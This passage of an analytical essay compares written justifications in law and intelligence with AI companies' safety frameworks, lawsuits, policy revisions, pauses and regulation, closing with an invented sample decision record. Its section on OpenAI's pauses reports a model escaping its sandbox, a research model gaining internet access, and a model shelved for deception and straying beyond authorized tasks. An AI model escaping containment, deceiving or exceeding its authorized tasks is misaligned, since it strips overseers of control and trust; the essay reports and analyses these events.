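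Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He feared that opponents of any policy would now search for hidden motives. The high threshold is meant to prevent that, but it also means that courts will let most false reasons stand unless the agency's own files contradict them. Ross's emails and his staff's testimony revealed much more about what had happened than his formal memorandum did, just as private notes revealed more about the Iran arms sales than the findings did.

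### The FBI's files on secret surveillance

Lawsuits uncovered those papers because the people affected knew about the decision and could challenge it, which targets of secret surveillance usually cannot do. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the FBI applies to a special court for permission to wiretap or search a suspected foreign agent. Only the government appears before the judge, who has to rely on its account of the facts.

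Since 2001 the FBI has used the Woods Procedures to keep its surveillance applications accurate. The agent on the case must compile a Woods File containing a document to support every factual claim, and a supervisor must certify it. To renew the surveillance, the agent must verify each claim again.

In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports 17 significant errors or omissions. One concerned Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer who had supplied allegations about Page. The FBI overstated his record as a source and did not get the description approved by the agent who handled him.

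To find out whether the Page case was unusual, the inspector general checked 29 other applications the court had approved between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the results.

| What the audit and follow-up reviews covered | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications in the sample | 29 |
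| Applications whose original Woods File the FBI could not find | 4 |
| Errors the government reported to the court | 209 |
| Errors the Justice Department considered material | 4 |
| Further claims with no support in the file, though the FBI later found it elsewhere | 209 |
| Woods Files missing, destroyed or incomplete, out of more than 7,000 applications | at least 183 |

The sample averaged about seven reported errors per application, but the department considered only 2 percent of the errors material, meaning roughly that they could have influenced the court. Officials told the court that many of the errors were typos or similarly small mistakes, according to press coverage posted by the Justice Department. An analysis in Lawfare also called the mistakes mostly technical and said that none had affected the outcome of an application. *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the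 IG Report* (2021), a post on the national security law blog emptywheel, argued instead that the two newly revealed material errors deserved the most attention.

Courthouse News reported in March 2020 that the inspector general's first memorandum on the 29 applications made no judgment about which problems were material. The Justice Department decided that itself, although it had helped write the applications and had an interest in finding few material problems. Its figure of four could be right, but it is not an independent finding.

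The court also wanted to know whether any error undermined an order it had already issued, while the inspector general wanted to know whether the process for checking files worked. A wrong date hardly matters for the court's purpose, but a supervisor who certified a file without noticing one might also have missed something worse. The inspector general criticized the FBI and the department for public statements that played down this risk.

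Even a perfect Woods File, with support for every sentence in an application, cannot show what the agent left out. Several of the worst problems in the Page case were omissions of facts that weakened the case against him. The January 1986 finding on Iran similarly left out North's plan to raise money.

The consequences were mostly institutional. The FBI accepted the findings, tightened its procedures and, in 2021, extended them to other kinds of FISA applications. One FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email about Page and received probation. The audit came years after some of the applications, and for most of that time an agent with a poor file had little reason to expect that anyone outside the FBI and the department would read it.

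### Renewing the NSA's surveillance program

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain communications without a warrant. He renewed the authorization about every 45 days for more than five years, so officials had to justify the same program in writing roughly 40 times.

Each renewal came with a memorandum on the terrorist threat. According to the Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the CIA wrote these memoranda at first, and the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence took over in 2005. Justice Department lawyers used them to decide whether the surveillance was still reasonable under the Constitution. Emptywheel's *Working Thread on Warrantless Wiretapping IG Report* (2009) describes the test as whether there was "a sufficient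 factual basis demonstrating a threat of terrorist attacks".

The memoranda probably became routine. CIA analysts wrote the main text, at first without knowing what it was for. The CIA director's chief of staff then added a closing paragraph, which said that the terrorists were able and willing to attack the United States again and recommended that the president continue the program. He recalled that a senior White House official had given him the paragraph. CIA lawyers reviewed the drafts and asked the analysts for more information about threats if the case for renewal was not compelling. The people who prepared the final document therefore knew what conclusion was expected.

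The American Civil Liberties Union, in *Wiretap Report Questions Effectiveness Of Illegal NSA Spying* (2009), read this as evidence that the White House had politicized the assessments. That may be too strong, since al-Qaeda did want to attack the United States again and an honest analyst could have said so every 45 days. The inspectors general interviewed more than 200 people, but Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) notes that several of the most important witnesses refused, including George Tenet, who ran the CIA when the program began, and John Yoo, who had written its legal justification.

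The test for renewal was a larger problem than any bias in the memoranda. It was whether a threat still existed, which was almost certain to be true for years after 2001. Officials did not have to report what the surveillance had achieved since the last renewal, or whether the dangers described in the previous memorandum had been real, so they could meet the requirement each time without learning anything that might lead them to stop.

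The only serious interruption came in March 2004, over the program's legal basis rather than the threat. Lawyers new to the program had reread the original legal opinion and concluded that it did not support everything the NSA was doing, a flaw that two years of renewals had not exposed. James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify the renewal. Bush renewed the program anyway, but changed parts of it after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign.

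The Page applications support the same conclusion. The inspector general found significant errors or omissions in the first request and in all three renewals, even though the agent was supposed to verify every fact again for each renewal.

### Specificity, readers and penalties compared

| Record | How specific it was | Who compared it | What a mismatch cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Often names exact outcomes, but many entries are vague | Academic auditors; few editors or reviewers | Usually nothing; sometimes a published correction letter |
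| Agency's reasons | Specific enough to rule out some later reasons | Opponents in court, then judges | The decision itself, unless the agency decided again |
| FISA application | One supporting document for each fact | A supervisor, then the inspector general years later | Embarrassment and new procedures; rarely a personal penalty |
| NSA threat memorandum | General evidence of a continuing threat | Officials inside the secret program | Almost nothing before March 2004 |

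The Woods File was the most specific of these records, and agents still made frequent errors in it. The reasons in court cases were less detailed but had much more effect, probably because of who read them. People who stood to lose from the end of DACA had a strong reason to study Duke's memorandum and could challenge it in court. A journal reviewer, however, gains nothing by finding a switched outcome, and an FBI supervisor who rejects a file delays an investigation that the FBI wants.

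However, these sources do not support a strict ranking. The trial audits cover whole sets of articles or random samples, so they can measure how often records and claims disagree. The inspector general chose the 29 FISA applications by judgment, so their error rate may not apply to the thousands of others. Court cases cannot provide a rate because people sue over only a small share of decisions and the Supreme Court hears very few of those suits.

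Strict penalties can also make a record less useful. An agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to start by listing every ground its lawyers can think of, so that no later argument will count as new. A long list protects the decision in court but makes it harder to tell which reason mattered.

A covert action finding is secret, like a FISA application, but no judge has to approve it. The *Chenery* rule does not apply to it either, because the Supreme Court has held that the president is not an "agency" under the statute that lets people challenge agency decisions.

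## What AI companies wrote before their decisions and did afterwards

AI companies, like presidents, make important decisions on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as unpublished test results. But they publish far more of their reasoning in advance than any president does for a covert action, so outsiders can compare that reasoning with what the companies did later.

The most important reason is the one that justifies the companies' existence. Leaders of several AI companies believe the technology could cause a catastrophe, yet they build the most advanced models. They argue that others will build such models anyway, and that having a careful company in the lead will make the outcome safer. They may be right, but the argument also suits anyone who wants to build AI for money or prestige, and every advance by a rival seems to confirm it.

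### Why worried people build advanced AI

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI argued that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

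OpenAI did not say what evidence would show this to be wrong, such as signs that its own progress was making rivals hurry. It did say that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

That promise included a probability and a time limit, so it was more specific than most covert action findings. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how likely it was to succeed. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new principles had dropped the promise. OpenAI had strong rivals by then, so the condition was no longer hypothetical. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also written that month that the answer to AGI's "ring of power" was to share the technology widely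 so that no one held the ring. If he believed this, he had an honest reason not to help a single project finish first.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, gave a fuller explanation in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that safety researchers need the most advanced, or "frontier", models because the worst problems might appear only in systems near human ability, and because some safety methods work only on large models. It added that researchers need to see how those methods change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on them is likely to prove it.

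Anthropic acknowledged that this kind of safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

The essay comes closer than the Charter to naming evidence against its own argument. Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and its job would be to warn the world and help prevent dangerous AI. The failure of its safety techniques would be "a key indicator" of this scenario, but Anthropic did not say how many failures would be enough or which tests would count. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so good test results could not rule out the pessimistic scenario.

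All of that concerns whether anyone can make AI safe, but the essay gives no measure of whether Anthropic's own participation helps. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, the researcher Andy Matuschak found no discussion of the incentives that would push founders, funders and employees to go faster, or of whether other companies would use Anthropic's safety research.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, put more weight on influence over other companies. He described a "Race to the Top" in which a responsible company attracts talent and customers, and rivals copy its practices to keep up. As part of his evidence, he said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He conceded that this approach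 works best for the leading company, and that leading also accelerates the field.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely, but he did not say what would persuade it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that Amodei asserted his optimism instead of arguing for it. The 2023 and 2026 reasons are compatible, and both may have motivated the founders from the start. But having several reasons makes the decision to build harder to refute. Even if researchers could do good safety work on smaller models, the argument from influence would still apply.

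Some of Anthropic's alleged early promises were never published. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier. In its 2023 essay, it had said only that it did not want to speed up AI progress and aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, which does not rule out releasing a leading model.

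### Private papers in Musk v. OpenAI

Companies write such essays for the public, but a lawsuit revealed some of what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other and to themselves. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its leaders in 2024, arguing that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. Both sides published documents that helped their case, so the selection is not neutral.

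On May 25, 2015, more than six months before the founders announced OpenAI, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." This is half of the reason AI companies now give in public, and it predates the Charter by three years, so OpenAI did not invent it later to excuse its success. But Altman wanted Musk's support, and Musk was openly worried about Google's AI work. Tetlock's experiments suggest that people who know their audience's views often adopt reasons that suit those views.

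The private and public records differ more on openness. In their December 2015 announcement, the founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, wrote to Musk and the others that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right approach for the time being because it would help with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

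In the mission statements in its official filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the public that it expected to publish less until it released the Charter, where it cited safety and security. Sutskever's email supports the claim that safety was an early concern. In the email, he also gave recruitment as a motive for openness, which the public statements left out.

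In late 2017, OpenAI's founders were discussing with Musk whether to create a for-profit company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in his diary that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a for-profit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". In its mission statement for that year, OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It set up a for-profit arm in 2019.

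OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had taken the diary out of context, and that Musk had wanted a for-profit company under his control. The context matters because a diary shows what someone thought on a particular day, and people in difficult negotiations consider many things they never do. Even so, the entry shows that Brockman saw the risk of a false public statement when he wrote it, which nobody could have learned from the mission statement.

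When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In testimony for the Musk case, Sutskever confirmed that before the dismissal he had sent independent directors a 52-page memorandum accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The private accusation was harsher than the public reason but consistent with it. It was still an accusation, and much of the evidence for it came from one other executive. Altman returned to his job within days.

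In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding, so the trial did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. As with the Iran arms sales, investigators learned most from papers not meant for publication, which they got only because someone had the power to demand them.

### Anthropic's written rule for pausing

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic promised to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It kept that promise six months later by publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework that specifies which model capabilities trigger which precautions.

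The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, was for models that could substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons. If a model reached a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

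Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times. The changelog in the 2026 version gives a date and usually a reason for each change. Several of the revisions loosened or removed a duty.

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three; a general argument about capabilities instead of tests fixed in advance | Frequent deadlines had crowded out better testing, and the best tests kept changing |
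| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promised to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one | Capabilities do not fall naturally into levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main dangers did not depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals did | If only careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace |
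| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information was too sensitive to share so widely |

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Neither lapse would have been visible if the policy had been vaguer. Anthropic then extended the deadline and dropped the numerical margin. Its reasons were sensible, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin reliably, but the company had set the rule, found the breach and chosen the remedy itself.

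The timing of version 2.2 is more awkward. Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, and began applying ASL-3 safeguards the same month. It called the change minor and made it in a footnote. Anthropic may have made the change because it could not meet the earlier standard in time. It may equally have noticed that the standard was badly written only when staff had to apply it, as often happens with new rules. The dated versions show the order of events but not the reason for the change.

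Something similar happened before Anthropic's much larger policy change in February 2026. The old policy required a written case explaining the risks from a model with goals of its own once a model could automate enough AI research. On February 10, Anthropic decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it released the previous model, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

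Anthropic (2026) defended the new version openly. It said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue the risk was low. But the tests did not prove the risk was high either, and by the time a long laboratory trial ended, more powerful models had appeared. Governments had moved slowly. The research organization RAND said the strongest security the old policy might require was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

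Anthropic also pointed out that it could have kept the promise by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that any company could meet them, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit. This is a good answer to the charge of simple bad faith. Reagan's officials worded the 1983 Nicaragua finding vaguely so that nobody could accuse them of exceeding it, whereas Anthropic dropped its rule in public and took the criticism.

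Anthropic nevertheless justified the change with a version of its founding reason. It had entered the field partly because others would build dangerous AI without it, and it now gave up a limit on its own conduct because others would carry on regardless. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Both uses of the argument may be correct, but an argument that can justify starting a company and later relaxing its main safeguard needs a limit.

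Anthropic's current policy includes some elements of a written finding. Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. If the existence of other companies' models is a major factor in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must publish a report that analyzes those competitors, explains how the comparison affected its decision, and describes its efforts to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report.

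That rule requires Anthropic to state and defend "others will do it anyway" each time it uses that reason. But the rule applies only if Anthropic itself concludes that the risk from AI across the industry is high and that the comparison with rivals mattered to its decision. An official who prefers another justification can therefore give that one instead.

### Was the pause a promise?

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change on the grounds that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

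In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on what rivals did, and had said only that they might revise it as they learned more. The critic argued that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that into the policy.

The defenders are right that the policy could change, but the critics have the better argument about how it read. A condition stated prominently in 2023 would have let readers check in 2026 whether less careful rivals had overtaken a company that stopped. Anthropic changed the rule because it expected this problem, though by its own account "this situation has not yet arisen".

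The leader of the rewrite had also been pushing for the change for about a year, while the published policy still contained the pause. Nobody expects companies to announce every policy change they debate privately, but people who relied on the pause could not know that a senior colleague of the people who wrote it was already arguing against it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Sophie Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, called the rewrite the most significant update to the policy so far. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered voluntary safety commitments worthless. That last view goes too far, because the first policy seems to have produced real work before it could ever have forced an expensive pause. Anthropic says it built better filters against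 requests for weapons information to comply with ASL-3, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

In place of some commitments, Anthropic now publishes "nonbinding" goals and grades its own progress. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its public reward program combined. The target date was January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and reports that the company reached the goal on October 6, 2026, after comparing its automated system with the results of rewards it had offered that year. The goal had a deadline and a comparison that Anthropic could have failed, but an outside reader would still have to take the company's word for the result.

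Capability thresholds have been harder to define precisely. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The threshold can count as crossed if overall AI progress reaches twice the pace expected without much help from AI. Since the July change, it does not count as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset this and overall progress stays steady. The revision is reasonable given Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, but it also narrows the circumstances in which the strictest parts of the policy apply. Version 3.4 of the policy was still the latest on Anthropic's website in early December.

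### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023. In it, the company promised to release only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower, and to keep developing only those at "high" or lower. The April 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and it must have safeguards for a model that reaches Critical even during development. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

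"Sufficiently minimized" leaves much to judgment, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees the framework. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly. This escape clause, which readers knew about in advance, is the kind of condition Anthropic's critics had wanted.

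The framework seems to have mattered in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and to preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to Axios, the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

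This is the best example here of a written standard that came before the decision it affected. OpenAI had defined the threshold more than a year earlier, and it acted on evidence that Astra *might* have reached it. But the incident alone might have made any company stop. Since both happened within several weeks, outsiders cannot tell how much the standard influenced the decision.

The next pause also followed an incident. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents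 before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

In this case, OpenAI made the rule after the problem occurred. By November, it was running frontier training without live internet access and had built a system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It had also introduced safety cases, and it required a review before staff could use a research model and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. These concrete changes could bind its next decisions, but they cannot be evidence that it was following a written rule in September.

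OpenAI made a more visible sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI would not release the model because it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

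OpenAI gave up a planned release under heavy competitive pressure and cited a safety standard, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such standards are only for show. But OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and announced the result. If it had recorded a passing score before testing began, outsiders could rule out a less flattering explanation, such as that the model was disappointing in other ways. Nothing in the reports suggests that such an explanation is true.

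### A delay that no rule required

On November 30, 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Amodei announced that it would also slow down, with a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had postponed training its next-generation model to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, while *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a delayed release. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it.

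The coverage did not mention any of the policy's conditions for a mandatory delay. In April, Anthropic had only added a sentence confirming that it could pause whenever it thought fit. A company can therefore pause without having promised to, and Anthropic's critics had feared worse. But a voluntary delay is easy to end. Amodei said the delay might continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he did not say what progress would be enough. Readers will therefore have no published standard in January for judging whether the company should resume.

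Other pressures may have played a part. Earlier in November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement of the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost, but the rise does not support the fear that investors would punish any company that slowed down alone.

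Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself. As in the February policy, Anthropic asks more of the whole industry than it is willing to do alone.

### When a warning becomes evidence

The founding reason, that careful people should build AI first, depends on a warning that AI is dangerous. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

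The plaintiffs have a strong motive to compare what the leaders wrote with what their companies do, and a court could impose a penalty. They may find it difficult to win, because a leader who warned of a danger and then built AI to reduce it has not obviously deceived anyone. The companies can also argue that stopping five American developers would leave others free to continue. If they do, a judge would have to examine that claim with evidence from both sides, which no company's published essay or policy has yet required.

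The suit could also make future records worse. In 1994 officials kept the Bosnia decision off paper because they feared a leak. A chief executive whose candid essay appears in a complaint has a similar reason to write less or to have lawyers do the writing.

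## Which parts of the finding system an AI company could use

An AI company could copy most of the finding system without waiting for a new law. Its chief executive could sign and date a written reason for a training run before it begins, give a copy to someone outside the company, and let the approval expire after a set time. As of December 2026, regulators require some of this for safety, but almost none of it for the decision to build a model.

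### What regulators already require

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause harm on a very large scale, which it calls systemic risk. A chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to meet them. Signing is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that signs must submit a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

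The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) was the first US law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, borrows much of California's text.

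| Part of a finding | EU Code | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature by the top official | Executives responsible for risk, but no personal signature | None | None; three contact people |
| Date before the action | Report due by release, not before training | Report due by release | Same as California |
| Stated purpose | Why the risks are acceptable | Intended uses of the model | Same as California |
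| Ban on retroactive approval | Risks must be acceptable before the company proceeds | None; 30 days to justify a changed safety framework | Same as California |
| Expiry | Update every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly review of the framework | Yearly review; new ownership and contact statement every two years |
| Outside reader | AI Office | The public; the state's emergency office for risks from internal use | The public; a new state office for risks from internal use |
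| Custody of copies | Technical records for 10 years after release | Uncensored originals for five years | Same as California |
| Penalty | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

The Code divides responsibility more carefully than the covert action statute does. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. A company can comply, for example, by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The White House made a similar separation after the Iran affair, when NSDD 286 barred the national security adviser and the NSC staff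 from carrying out covert actions. But when these jobs are divided among several people, no one person at the company has to attest that the stated reason is the real one.

The timing requirement is weaker, because a company may finish training a model months before it has to submit its reasons. The company must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for proceeding. The 48-hour rule for findings similarly allows a short record first and the full document afterwards.

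California lets a company give its reasons even later. A developer that materially changes its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it can change a rule and act under the new one before writing down why. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is stricter and requires a dated log of what changed and why for every update. The company must also send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days after the update is approved.

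The Code also includes something close to an expiry date. A company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. But permission to use the model does not lapse automatically if an update is late, whereas a finding under NSDD 286 did lapse automatically.

The record-keeping rule has a gap. Companies must keep track of their key decisions about risk, but they need not keep the information in one place and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request". A company could therefore wait for that request before choosing what to put in the file.

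The two states also collect confidential summaries of what companies conclude about catastrophic risks from using models internally. These are due every three months unless the company has another reasonable schedule, which New York must accept. Both laws exempt the summaries from public-records requests. They require officials to review reports of serious incidents but don't require them to review the summaries, so a candid summary could go unread.

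New York may do more with its copies of the summaries, because its new office can pass them to other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. The office can also write new reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it could ask for more than the statute lists.

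An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day federal review of AI models before release, but The Next Web reported that the benchmarks for judging the models' cyber abilities are classified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies would have to restrict their own employees' access during the review and keep detailed logs. Like a finding, such a review lets officials see the evidence but leaves the public unable to check their judgment.

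### The reason these reports leave out

A company that trains a model to stay ahead of a rival could comply with all of these rules without disclosing that reason. It could truthfully tell the AI Office why the risks were acceptable and tell Californians that the model was for programming and research.

The nearest requirement is in the "Reasons for proceeding" part of the Model Report, where a company must describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision. A candid company might mention competition there. But the requirement is about how the company judged the risk, and an account of which committee met and what tests it saw would probably satisfy it.

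Regulators have a fair reason to consider only risk. A model is equally dangerous whether its makers wanted money or hoped to protect the world, and private companies do not normally need the state to approve their motives. A company's strategic reason matters when the company uses it to excuse a risk, by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise do worse. The claim about the rival is then part of the safety argument, and outsiders need to be able to check it. Anthropic's current policy requires a report on competitors in some such cases, but Anthropic decides when that requirement applies.

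The state laws tie their main reports to making a model available to outsiders, so they also don't require one when a company commits to training. European law reaches further, and Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover even models a company never releases. But a duty to assess a model's risks during development does not require the company to record why it began developing the model.

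### A specimen record

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, wrote the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample safety policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU Code. The record below is a similar example for a single decision. Northfield, its rival Calder, and the figures are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Northfield will start training Model N on February 1, 2027, and may spend up to $900 million on it. |
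| Signature | The chief executive, January 15, 2027. She wrote the next two entries herself. |
| Claim | If we do not train N, Calder will have the most capable model by the end of 2027. Its safeguards against weapons misuse are weaker than ours. |
| Other motives | We expect N to earn $2 billion in its first year. If Calder were not close behind us, we would still train N, but nine months later. |
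| Evidence | For: Calder has leased a data center twice the size of ours. An outside evaluator got past its weapons filter in 4 of 10 attempts and past ours in 1 of 10. Against: we do not know when Calder will start training, and two of our last three warnings about it were wrong. |
| Rejected options | Wait nine months: we would probably lose the lead. Train a smaller model: it would meet our needs for safety research but would not keep us ahead of Calder. Agree on a joint delay: we asked Calder on December 3 and got no reply. |
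| Forecasts | 70 percent: by October 31, 2027, Calder releases a model that beats our current best on a public test named in the appendix. 30 percent: Calder brings its release date forward within three months of our announcing N. |
| Expiry | July 15, 2027. Training stops unless the chief executive signs a renewal that reports on both forecasts. |
| What would reverse the decision | We will pause N for nine months if Calder postpones its next model to 2028, or if the evaluator rates its safeguards as good as ours. We will stop at once if N crosses our weapons threshold before its safeguards are ready. |
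| Copies | The board's risk committee, the outside evaluator and the company's law firm, all on January 15. |

Several entries address failures in the finding system. The January 1986 finding on Iran listed three purposes without showing which would have been enough on its own, so Northfield has to say what it would do if its main reason disappeared. The chief executive writes the claim herself so that rereading it can remind her what she was thinking. Copies go outside the company the day she signs, so tearing up the original would achieve little.

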